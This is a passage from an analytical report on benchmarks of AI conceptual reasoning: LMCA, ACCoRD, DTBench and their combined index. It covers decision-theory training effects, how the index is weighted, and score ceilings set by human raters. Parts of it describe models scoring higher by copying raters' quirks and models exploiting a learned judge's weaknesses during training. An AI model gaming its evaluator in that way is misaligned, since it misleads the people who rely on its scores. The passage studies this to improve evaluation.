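For every prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses and graded each by the average number of points it would have earned against the other 15. They then reinforced the responses that did better than the group's average. Suppose eight responses cooperate and eight defect:

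- A cooperating response meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 = −0.07.
- A defecting response meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 = 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so the training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any other mixture, even though each member would get 1 point if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected.

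Kimi's written reasoning changed accordingly. In one prompt, Kimi ran a market stall and a copy of it ran another, and each could hold its price or slash it. Before training, Kimi wrote that slashing the price would earn more whatever the other stall did, but it chose to hold because its copy would reach the same conclusion. After 70 steps of training, it still mentioned the copy but chose to slash the price.

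The change extended to abstract questions. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. If both directions had been equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 95,000 tries. The net change of 22 answers was about 32% of the answers that had initially agreed only with EDT.

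Kimi's new view was not very consistent. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But it never agreed, before or after training, that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, even though most LessWrong users recommend cooperating. Kimi's reasoning about the LessWrong question seemed to lead it back to the view that cooperation is rational.

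The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to produce, and they think a company is very unlikely to train its models on games exactly like these. Ordinary training with several agents might push models towards causal decision theory much more weakly, and later training might reverse the effect.

The experiment nevertheless weakens the argument that capable models favour EDT because EDT is right. The researchers rewarded Kimi for defecting but gave it no new argument for CDT, and its opinions still shifted toward CDT. Some other feature of training could similarly be moving models toward EDT.

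### From answers to actions

We can't predict what a model will do as a player from its correct answer to "What does EDT recommend?" Kundu and colleagues tested nine models, mostly recent ones, as players in a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, reaching 100% cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player, which is the CDT argument for defecting. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, then fell to zero at higher levels. This pattern fits neither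 theory, because CDT always favours defecting and EDT's case for cooperating gets stronger as similarity rises.

The models that did respond to similarity interpreted the number in different ways. If it is the chance that both players make the same choice, EDT starts to favour cooperation at 71% with the payoffs in the first table. More often, the models' written reasoning assumed that a player who didn't copy them would defect. Defecting is then always worth 1, while cooperating is worth 3 times the similarity, so EDT favours cooperation above about 33%. Two models could therefore both follow EDT and still choose differently at 50% similarity.

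The models' reasons for cooperating were mostly selfish. A model judge checked their reasoning for 17 possible justifications and found that each player's own gain was important throughout, while concern for both players' total gain was mostly absent. The argument that similar players will reason alike appeared more often as the players became more similar, in up to 96% of responses. As in mathematics, though, the written reasons may not have produced the choice.

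Some models also cooperated significantly less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which is very little evidence about what the other player will do.

A DTBench question can state that a predictor is 99% accurate or that another agent is an exact copy, but in practice a model has to estimate the accuracy or similarity itself. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to judge their similarity to another model from its written reasoning, the models consistently rated themselves as highly similar. An estimate that is too high can lower the payoff of a model that follows EDT. With the payoffs in the first table, such a model will cooperate if it estimates a 99% chance that the two choices match, and its expected payoff will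 be 2.97 points. If the true chance is 50%, it will get 1.5 points on average, half of what it would have got by defecting.

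## Combining three benchmarks into one index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA, ACCoRD and DTBench into a single number, the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), to indicate roughly how well a model handles conceptual questions overall. However, a model can be nearly perfect on DTBench and still judge arguments less well than experts.

### How the index is calculated

Before averaging the three scores, the researchers have to put them on a common scale. On the index, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score. LMCA needs no adjustment at the bottom, because random ratings have a correlation of about 0 with the experts' ratings. ACCoRD already runs from random guessing to perfect consistency. DTBench does need adjusting, because a model that guesses gets 40% of the questions right. Cooper and colleagues' announcement describes only the two ends of the scale, and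 the simplest formula that fits them is

rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − 40) / (100 − 40),

with accuracy in per cent. Claude Fable 5's 98% then becomes 100 × 58/60 = 96.7. Without this step, a model that guessed throughout would get 0.2 × 40 = 8 points on the index instead of 0.

The index is then

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench.

A perfect model would score an estimated 91 on the index, because noise in the human ratings limits LMCA scores to about 85 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). The researchers could have stretched the LMCA scale so that 85 became 100, but then every published score would change whenever they revised their estimate of that limit.

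### Results in August 2026

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the models that Cooper and colleagues had tested by 10 August 2026, with 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1), about 17 points below the ceiling. If a second model had the same margin of error and the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference between the two scores would be 2.1 × √2, or about 3 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because all models answer the same questions and so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

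Very different models could get the same total. If Opus 5, like Fable 5, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, DTBench would contribute 19.3 points, leaving 54.3 for LMCA and ACCoRD together. The table shows three ways to reach 54.3. The ACCoRD scores are invented, and the LMCA scores are calculated from them.

| ACCoRD score | LMCA score needed | Average of all three parts with equal weights |
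|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| 70 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| 90 | 60.4 | 82.4 |

The models in the first and last rows have the same index score. The first would judge arguments fairly well but hold opinions that often contradict one another, while the last would have consistent opinions but weaker judgement. Someone choosing a model to review philosophical essays should prefer the first.

### The trend and the forecast

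CRI scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues see no sign that the rise is flattening. Each point on their trend line represents a model that was its developer's most generally capable at release. The data for GPT-4 are incomplete because the model refused to fully answer 18% of the ACCoRD items.

Benchmark scores can usually put models in order, but they don't show how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI research has no scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. A straight line on this chart therefore doesn't mean that conceptual reasoning has improved at a steady rate.

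LMCA's score, for example, is a correlation, and the square of a correlation is the share of the variation in the experts' ratings that a straight-line fit to the model's ratings accounts for. A rise in score from 20 to 40 increases this share by 12 percentage points, from 4% to 16%, while a rise from 60 to 80 increases it by 28 points, from 36% to 64%. Progress that looks steady when measured by the correlation therefore looks like acceleration when measured by its square, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

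The forecast that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027 assumes that scores will keep rising at the same pace. If Opus 5's LMCA score was 67, as in the middle row of the table, the best model would have to gain 18 points in a year to reach the ceiling. Models' scores could begin to bunch together before then. Gains might also slow near the top, because the critiques that strong models still misjudge are presumably the hard ones.

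Developers have released several stronger models since August. Hong notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's general capability index in November. Evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, give some idea of how newer models do on LMCA. METR ran the benchmark on Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. In findings Anthropic published in the system card, METR reported that Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models across METR's tests, but was still "subexpert" on LMCA and an open-ended research task, the two tests that needed the most judgement.

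Later reports are consistent with this. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to tasks whose results are easy to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of METR's wider update of 20 November, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary doesn't name the dataset, but it is probably LMCA, which METR had used before.

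So LMCA had probably not saturated by late November 2026. This agrees with the forecast but is only weak evidence for it, since we would expect the same result if saturation were three years away. A useful test would need LMCA scores for the autumn's models, calculated in the same way as those from August. Even then, the answer may stay unclear for a while. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

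### Whether the three parts measure one ability

Averaging several tests makes the most sense if they measure the same thing, because their separate errors then partly cancel out. In their announcement, Cooper and colleagues don't report how closely the three benchmarks correlate.

A high correlation would be weak evidence anyway. Newer models tend to score higher on nearly every test, so any two benchmarks will correlate across models of different ages, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate across children of different ages. Statisticians can remove the effect of age with a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between two tests, and a and b are their correlations with release date, the partial correlation is

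(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose LMCA and ACCoRD each correlated at 0.9 with release date and at 0.81 with each other. The partial correlation controlling for release date would be (0.81 − 0.81)/0.19 = 0, so the 0.81 is what we'd expect from two unrelated abilities that both improved over time. If the two tests correlated at 0.9 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and the case for a shared ability would be much stronger.

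The existing evidence is thin. In his experiment with reworded critiques, Oesterheld found only a weak link between models' consistency and their judgement of arguments. The gap between the best models' scores on DTBench and LMCA proves little, because two tests of the same ability can differ in difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* offers a way to investigate that possibility.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 rubrics to rate what each question demands of a model, and builds a profile of each model's abilities from the questions the model gets right. The study covered 15 models and 63 tasks, and the profiles could predict performance on new questions. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, contradictory claims about AI reasoning arise because tests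 require very different levels of the same abilities. Applying this method to the CRI could show whether LMCA requires an ability that DTBench doesn't, or just a higher level of the same ability.

Cooper and colleagues name three models (Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) that lead their companies' models on many outside benchmarks but not on the CRI. At first sight, this suggests that conceptual reasoning, as the index measures it, is partly separate from general capability.

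The Anthropic example is weaker than it looks. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes Opus 5 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price. But on the company's version of Epoch AI's index, Opus 5 scored 160.7 (95% confidence interval 157.4 to 167.1) and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5). The intervals overlap almost completely. When two models are this close, either could come first on the CRI by chance.

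This question matters for the index's purpose because Cooper and colleagues hope developers can improve conceptual reasoning selectively. A rising CRI score doesn't show that a developer has done so if the model improved equally at everything else. A more direct measure would be the gap between a model's CRI score and the score its general capability predicts. If nearly all models had tiny gaps, the index would be little more than another measure of general capability.

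An index can still be useful if its parts measure different things. A decathlon score combines results from the shot put and the 1,500 metres, even though they test different skills. The total depends on a judgement about how much each event should count.

### The choice of weights

Cooper and colleagues give no argument for the 60/20/20 split in their announcement, although they call LMCA their primary conceptual dataset and say they may change the weights. Favouring LMCA is defensible because it comes closest to the work they want models to do. But LMCA depends mostly on one person's ratings, so a high weight gives her unusual judgements a lot of influence.

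Equal weights would need a reason too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities and gives each a weight of 10% "to prioritize breadth". Breadth is a better reason for equal weights in a test of general intelligence than in a three-part index, where a third of the score would depend on decision theory, a specialised topic.

The choice can change which model comes first. In this invented example, model X judges arguments better and model Y is more consistent:

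| | LMCA | ACCoRD | DTBench | CRI | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 60 | 90 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| Model Y | 62 | 75 | 95 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

One point on LMCA counts as much as three on either of the other tests. X's 8-point lead on LMCA is therefore worth 24 points on the other tests, where Y leads by a combined 20, so X ranks first. With equal weights, Y's 20-point lead would easily outweigh X's 8.

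The totals alone can't show whether Opus 5 would keep its lead under equal weights, but the part scores can. Epoch AI takes its LMCA and DTBench results from the index's public leaderboard. Given these two scores and the total, anyone can work out the third:

ACCoRD = 5 × CRI − 3 × LMCA − DTBench,

where DTBench is the rescaled score. Rounding matters here, because an error of 0.05 in the total changes the ACCoRD result by 0.25.

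The index also leaves out a model's ability to produce arguments. Cooper and colleagues have a method for measuring this with LMCA. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues describe the second model's ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add such a measure to the index. Until they do, a model that recognises good objections but never thinks of any could get a high score.

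### When a part stops separating models

DTBench already has little effect on the order of the top models. If one model answers 98% of its questions correctly and another 96%, they differ by 3.3 points after rescaling but only 0.7 on the index, well inside Opus 5's margin of ±2.1. DTBench mostly adds the same 19 or 20 points to every strong model's score, so the ranking among those models depends on LMCA and ACCoRD, weighted three to one.

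If LMCA saturated as well, only ACCoRD would still distinguish the best models, and it accounts for just 20 points of the index. A chance difference of 2 points on LMCA would move the index by 1.2 points, as much as a real difference of 6 points on ACCoRD. The index would also level off, which a reader could easily mistake for slower progress in conceptual reasoning.

Cooper and colleagues plan to retire saturated benchmarks and add new ones, as other indices regularly do. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, all once standard tests of hard questions, as "legacy" evaluations. The company has also replaced several tests with harder versions.

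Removing a benchmark from the index changes every score. If Cooper and colleagues dropped DTBench and kept the other two in the same ratio, the weights would become 75% and 25%. Opus 5, again assuming 98% on DTBench, would fall from 73.6 to 54.3/0.8 = 67.8, although the model had not changed. The ceiling would also fall, to 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 100 = 88.75. The researchers would have to recalculate all the older scores to avoid a dip in the trend line that didn't reflect model performance.

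### Fitting an index to the data

Some indices avoid fixed weights by estimating them statistically. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* places models on a single scale using results from many benchmarks. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it relies on item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A program estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In the standard version of the theory, the expected score is

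1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%. Increasing capability from 180 to 190 raises the expected score only from 95% to 98%. A benchmark therefore has little influence on the estimates for models far above its difficulty, so nobody has to decide when to retire it.

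This approach also works when some results are missing. Anthropic's version used 97 benchmark results for Mythos 5, 64 for Opus 5 and 46 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic repeated the calculation 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so its error bars reflect the choice of benchmarks. The CRI has only three parts, so a comparable check would mean leaving out one of them.

Fitted scores have their own drawbacks. Anthropic recalculates the whole scale when it adds models, so old scores shift slightly. The units can also be arbitrary. On Anthropic's scale, for example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 by definition. Some designs give the units a meaning. *The NCRI domains* describes another fitted reasoning index, on which a gain of ten points doubles a model's odds of solving a task of any given difficulty.

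A fitted index also requires judgements about what to include. *The NCRI domains* excludes tests of obscure facts from the calculation on the grounds that remembering a fact is not reasoning about it. Someone could similarly exclude ACCoRD from the CRI by arguing that consistency is a sign of good reasoning rather than part of it.

The assumption of a single underlying capability is the biggest problem for Cooper and colleagues' purpose. If a model judged arguments much better than its other results predicted, a one-dimensional fit would treat most of the difference as error, but that difference is what Cooper and colleagues hope to find. Fixed weights at least keep it in the score, so they seem the better choice for now, provided that readers can also see the three component scores.

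### Who can check the results

The work was a collaboration with Anthropic. Two of the six people who wrote the announcement, Joe Benton and Ethan Perez, work there, and the company published it on its Alignment Science blog. An Anthropic model came first. This doesn't show that the results are biased towards Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first in the 2025 tests of LMCA. But a company that helps to build a test may learn what scores well on it, so readers have reason to want independent results.

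Outsiders can check some parts of the index more easily than others. The weights are public, and Epoch AI links to a paper and code for DTBench. But LMCA, the part that matters most, is available only on request from Redwood Research. Epoch AI's charts copy their results from the leaderboard, so they would repeat any mistake in it.

Restricting access probably helps keep the critiques and their ratings out of training data. Qwen 3.6-27B became a better judge of LMCA critiques after training on the experts' ratings, so a developer that trained on the dataset could raise its model's score without improving the model as much on other arguments. Cooper and colleagues don't say in the announcement which developers have access, or whether any of them has used the ratings in training.

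METR's tests show that an outside group can get the dataset and run it. METR (2026) used LMCA again for Claude Opus 5.5, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. For a stronger check, a group with no ties to either organisation could rerun the August models on LMCA and then test them on new critiques that no developer has seen.

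## What a score means when models judge better than the raters

LMCA scores a model by how closely its ratings match those of human experts. As long as models judge arguments much worse than the experts do, a closer match nearly always means better judgement. Once a model is about as good as the experts, many of the remaining differences between its ratings and theirs come from the experts' own mistakes. Suppose a critique deserves 0.7, but the rater overlooks its main point and gives it 0.3. A model that also overlooks the point will score better than one that notices it and answers 0.7.

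### Where the ceiling of 85 comes from

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labelling as a kind of measurement, with errors that depend on the item, the annotator and the circumstances. In the simplest version,

rating = true quality + error.

For an LMCA critique, "true quality" can mean the overall rating that the rubric would support after unlimited careful thought. Some critiques may have no such rating, because careful people would keep disagreeing about them. The calculation then counts each person's disagreement with the common view as an error, even if it isn't a mistake.

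If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the variance of the ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of true quality plus the variance of the errors. The reliability ρ is the share that comes from true quality:

ρ = variance of true quality / variance of ratings.

We'd expect the same correlation between two raters whose errors are independent and equally large, because their ratings have only true quality in common.

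Now let M be a model's ratings, R the human ratings, T true quality and E the human errors. The covariance of two lists is the average product of their distances from their means, and correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations (σ). Since R = T + E,

cov(M, R) = cov(M, T) + cov(M, E).

If the model's ratings are unrelated to the raters' errors, the last term is zero. Dividing by σ_M × σ_R then gives

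corr(M, R) = corr(M, T) × σ_T/σ_R = corr(M, T) × √ρ.

Errors in the human ratings shrink every model's score by the same factor, √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the ratings. Statisticians call this attenuation. A judge whose ratings correlated perfectly with true quality would therefore have a correlation of only √ρ with the human ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that such a judge would score about 85, which implies a reliability of 0.85² ≈ 0.72. A model whose ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with true quality would score 0.9 × 85 = 76.5.

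The estimate of the ceiling is rough. If it were based only on the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Emery Cooper had rated by 2025, and their ratings correlated at 0.72, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80 to 88, so a model that scored 87 would not clearly have passed the ceiling.

A judge can score better when the human ratings it is compared with are made more carefully. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues calculated how a judge would do if it always gave the raters' final average after discussion. Its custom weighted loss would be 0.126 against Emery Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against the ratings she had rechecked. GPT-5's loss was 0.206 against her first ratings and 0.169 against the final average, although its own ratings did not change.

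The score a perfect judge would get also depends on the mix of critiques. Suppose a new version of LMCA contained only decent critiques, so that the variance in true quality fell to a quarter of what it is now while the raters' errors stayed the same size. The reliability would fall from 0.72 to about 0.39, and a perfect judge would score only 63. Adding harder critiques may therefore help separate good models while lowering the highest score any of them should get.

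### How the worse judge can score higher

Raters make random mistakes, but they also have stable quirks. In the freedom example, Emery Cooper found a thought experiment much less convincing than her three colleagues did. One case doesn't establish a habit, but if a rater consistently gave low marks to critiques that rely on intuitions about invented cases, a model could learn to do the same.

In an invented example, true quality explains 72.25% of the variance in the ratings, the rater's quirks explain 10% and random slips explain 17.75%. A perfect judge scores 100 × √0.7225 = 85. A model that knows the true quality of every critique but adds the rater's quirks scores 100 × √0.8225, or about 91. (The estimated ceiling for the whole index is also about 91, by coincidence.) This model scores higher than the perfect judge but is a worse judge, because its ratings correlate at √(0.7225/0.8225)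 = 0.94 with true quality.

| Model | Correlation with true quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 85 |
| Copies the quirks, makes no other errors | 0.94 | 91 |
| Copies the quirks, makes some random errors | 0.88 | 85 |
| Has no quirks, makes some random errors | 0.92 | 78 |

Scores can mislead even if no model has passed the ceiling. In the last two rows, the model without quirks judges arguments better than the error-prone copier but scores 7 points lower.

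An estimate based on agreement between raters counts one rater's quirk as error, because it reduces agreement, but counts a quirk that all the raters share as quality. If 5 of the 72.25 percentage points in the example came from a prejudice common to all the experts, a perfect judge without the prejudice would score 82 (100 × √0.6725) instead of 85.

### Training on the experts' ratings

A developer who trains a model on an expert's ratings rewards it for predicting those ratings, including the expert's errors. The model can memorise a random slip, but this doesn't help it predict the ratings of new critiques. Learning the expert's quirks does help, because they recur. Testing the model on unseen critiques, the usual precaution, doesn't reveal that it has learned these quirks, because the same expert rated those critiques too.

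*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* makes some allowance for uncertain ratings. Its model, Qwen 3.6-27B, assigned probabilities to the digits 0 to 9 and was trained to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small misses were penalised less than large ones. This makes random errors in the ratings less harmful, but it doesn't correct for an expert's quirks, because the curve is centred on a rating that already includes them.

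In the longest training run, the researchers trained the model on only 262 critiques, 12 times each. On new critiques, its weighted ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053. Much of that improvement is probably real, since the shorter runs mainly taught the model to recognise plainly bad critiques, where a rater's quirks matter less. But nobody can tell from the error alone how much the model learned about arguments and how much it learned about Emery Cooper's quirks.

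The researchers hope that such a judge could provide the reward for training other models to reason well. They expect those models to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses, which would include any quirks it had copied. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes a similar point about learned evaluators. These evaluators can grade answers that no program can check, but their standards still come from the data and criteria that people gave them, and their biases matter more as developers rely on them more.

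### Below, level with and above the raters

If a second expert rated the LMCA critiques as accurately as the first and made independent errors, their ratings would correlate at 0.72, the reliability of the ratings. The second expert would therefore score about 72, well below the ceiling of about 85. Under these assumptions, a model that scores 72 judges as well as a single expert, and a model that scores between 72 and 85 judges better than a single expert.

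The table gives three invented cases that fit a ceiling of 85. The rater's typical error is 0.15 in all three, and all errors are independent. The last column applies when the model and the rater differ by 0.4. If the errors follow bell curves, with a typical size of a for the rater and b for the model, the model's error accounts on average for b²/(a² + b²) of the difference.

| Model compared with the rater | Model's typical error | Score | Model's average share of a 0.4 difference |
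|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 0.30 | 53 | 0.32 |
| Level | 0.15 | 72 | 0.20 |
| Above | 0.075 | 81 | 0.08 |

When a model judges much worse than the raters, its disagreements with them are mostly its own mistakes, and a developer can safely treat the ratings as an answer key. When it judges as well as they do, a disagreement is as likely to be the rater's mistake as the model's. When it judges better, most disagreements come from errors in the ratings, and training the model to remove those disagreements would make it worse. A rising score still indicates better judgement at this stage, but only if the model isn't learning the raters' errors.

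If the estimated ceiling of 85 is right, better judgement cannot raise a score above it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the people who labelled emotions into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score models. If a model still beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the study sensibly treats the result as a warning that the ceiling may be too low, the test labels may have leaked, or the two calculations may have followed different procedures. It rules out the conclusion that the model is superhuman. For LMCA, copied quirks are another possible cause.

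Models had probably not reached the raters' level by autumn 2026, since METR judged Claude Mythos 5.1 "subexpert" in a verdict that Anthropic published. Claude Opus 5's total on the index is less conclusive. Assuming Opus 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, its LMCA score was above 72 if its ACCoRD score was below about 55, and below 72 otherwise.

Matching the average of several human ratings is easier than matching one person's rating, so comparisons between models and raters need care. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of judging scientific figures, an AI agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities and that the agent's result doesn't show superhuman ability. Suppose four raters and a model all have a typical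 error of 0.15. Two of the raters will typically differ by 0.15 × √2 = 0.21. The model will typically differ from the average of all four by only 0.15 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.17, because some of the raters' errors cancel out, so it will seem better than the raters even though it is equally accurate.

### Why one disagreement doesn't show who erred

The shares in the table are averages over many disagreements. In any one case, a model that is usually wrong may have noticed something the expert missed. We also can't tell from the score whether the model or the rater is more accurate, because swapping the two lists doesn't change their correlation. A model with a typical error of 0.30 scores 53 against a rater with a typical error of 0.15, and would score the same if the errors were swapped. We need further evidence, such as a second expert's judgment, to tell these cases apart.

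For a single critique, the further evidence has to be a reason that people can check, such as the logical error in the mistaken Aunt Dahlia reply. The freedom critique offers no such reason, so if a model and Emery Cooper disagreed about it, neither could show that the other was wrong.

Researchers in other fields can often settle a disputed label by going back to the source material. *TamilEOT* (2026) concerns software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. One person checked the dataset's labels by listening to 197 clips. On three clips, this listener disagreed with all seven of the project's labellers, and when the researchers listened again, they found that the labellers were right.

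Written criteria can help too. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), ten people, mostly graduate-level researchers, and language models used the same criteria to decide which questions to remove from a benchmark. The study found that the models were on average more rigorous at removing questions that ought to go. The models seem to have judged better than the human raters, but somebody had to decide which questions ought to go. That was manageable because the criteria concerned such things as whether a question had a clean, verifiable result, which is easier to settle than whether a thought experiment is convincing.

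### Mistakes that models and raters share

The attenuation formula assumes that a model's errors are independent of the raters'. If they aren't, the score becomes

100 × (τ√ρ + c√((1 − ρ)(1 − τ²))),

where τ (tau) is the model's correlation with true quality and c is the correlation between its errors and the raters'. With a reliability of 0.7225, a model with a τ of 0.9 and independent errors scores 76.5. A model with a τ of only 0.8 scores 77.5 if its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the raters'. A modest overlap in mistakes is therefore enough to put the weaker judge ahead.

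Some overlap seems likely, because language models learn about philosophy from books, journals, blogs and forums, as did the people who rated LMCA. A model may even have seen Oesterheld's blog post, one of the position texts, during training, along with discussions of it.

Philosophical fashions could have the same effect. A rater who accepts the published objections to person-affecting views will mark down the critique about selecting a deaf child, and a model that has read many of the same objections may do so too. Their agreement will look like evidence that both are right, but if philosophers later decide that the objections were weak, both will have made the same mistake.

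Rechecking the largest disagreements with model judges, as Emery Cooper did, corrects real mistakes but misses those the models share. Suppose a rater and a model each sort 100 critiques into good and bad, each gets 20 wrong, and 4 of those mistakes are the same. They disagree on 32 critiques, 16 because of the rater and 16 because of the model. If the rater rechecks all 32 and corrects all 16 of their own mistakes, the 4 that the model also made remain.

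The model's agreement with the ratings has risen from 68% to 84%, although it is still right only 80% of the time. A second model that is equally accurate but makes unrelated errors would agree with the corrected ratings about 78% of the time. The corrected ratings are much better than the original ones, but they favour the model that took part in the checking. The effect should be smaller in LMCA, because Cooper rechecked only the largest disagreements. The researchers also looked for critiques that confused their model judges, which partly offsets the effect.

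A rater might also change a correct rating because the model argued well for a wrong one, though nobody did so in this example. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even after the debaters had researched their topics and practised. Most of the advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly, and experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

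That is only indirect evidence about LMCA, because an expert who reads a model's verdict on a short critique has time to think and isn't in a live conversation. The verdicts also seemed to help Cooper much less than rereading did, which suggests they had little influence. The risk will probably grow as models get better at explaining their ratings.

### Errors in answer keys

Tests with a single correct answer per question have a similar ceiling. Each label in TamilEOT had two sources. The researchers estimated that labels were 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed, which was 62.3% of the test, and 93.5% accurate elsewhere, for a weighted average of 97.1%. *TamilEOT* notes that a score much above that would mean a model was agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.1%, so those mistakes weren't yet limiting its score.

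Errors in the answer key would matter more near the top of the score range. Suppose a yes-or-no test has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 29 of them. A perfect model scores 97.1%. A model that makes the same 29 mistakes as the key and gets another 10 questions wrong scores 99.0%, although only 96.1% of its answers are correct.

Labels can favour a model if annotators saw its answers while labelling. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test of sorting pictures of data-centre hardware into 24 classes, annotators saw suggestions from the model Qwen3.5. On 782 images where two annotators agreed, Qwen3.5 then scored 80.4% and Google's Gemma 3 scored 73.3%, a lead of about 56 images. If both annotators accepted a wrong suggestion on an image that Gemma 3 had right, Qwen3.5 would gain a point and Gemma 3 would lose one. Just 28 such images, less than 4% of the total, would therefore account for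 the whole lead. There is no evidence that this happened, and Qwen3.5 may be the better model. The paper treats these figures as only a rough guide to the effect of wrong labels, partly because of the suggestions.

### Tests without a human ceiling

A test can measure performance beyond the best human result when a program can check the work. In *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) asks models to construct fourteen kinds of mathematical objects. A program checks that each object meets the requirements and compares its quality with a reference, which in some cases is the best published result. An object that matches the reference scores 1, and a better one scores higher. The score doesn't depend on agreement with a human judge, and mathematicians can trust it even for objects they could never have found themselves.

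Nothing comparable exists for critiques of utilitarianism. If a critique were better than anything a philosopher had written, someone would still have to recognise that. LMCA's scale also stops at 1, and a critique can already score 1 by refuting a position and being well written.

Some researchers instead look for more information in tests that have become too easy to separate models by score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates a model's capability by comparing its transcripts from such a test with those of reference models whose capability is already known. For conceptual reasoning, if the reference models' capability were measured by human ratings, the raters' errors would carry over into the estimates. If it were measured by benchmarks in mathematics or coding, the estimates might reflect general capability instead of judgement about arguments.

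### Effects on the three parts of the index

LMCA is the part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index most likely to mis-score a model that judges better than the raters, because its answer key consists entirely of human judgements of quality. It also carries 60% of the index's weight. In the example with quirks, the copying model's lead of nearly 6 points over the perfect judge would become 3.4 points on the index, which is larger than Claude Opus 5's margin of error of ±2.1.

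This problem affects ACCoRD less, because a model can satisfy its constraints without matching anyone's opinion of an argument. But people approved the 567 constraints, so a model that understood a question better than they did could lose points where a constraint was wrong.

DTBench is the least exposed to this problem. Anyone who doubts an answer can repeat the calculation, so a model that found a mistake in the key could show it. A few mistakes in the key would still matter for comparing the best models. Claude Fable 5 missed only about 8 of the 407 questions, and if the key were wrong on 4 of those, about half of its apparent errors would be errors in the key.

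## Testing reasoning that human raters cannot grade reliably

Once a model judges arguments about as well as the experts, its agreement with their ratings is no longer a good measure of its judgement. Researchers then need better ratings, or tests that depend less on ratings. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. They have tested most of their proposals on medicine, mathematics, code or factual claims, where an answer key shows whether a method worked. The evidence that these methods would work for conceptual questions is therefore mostly indirect.

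### More careful human ratings

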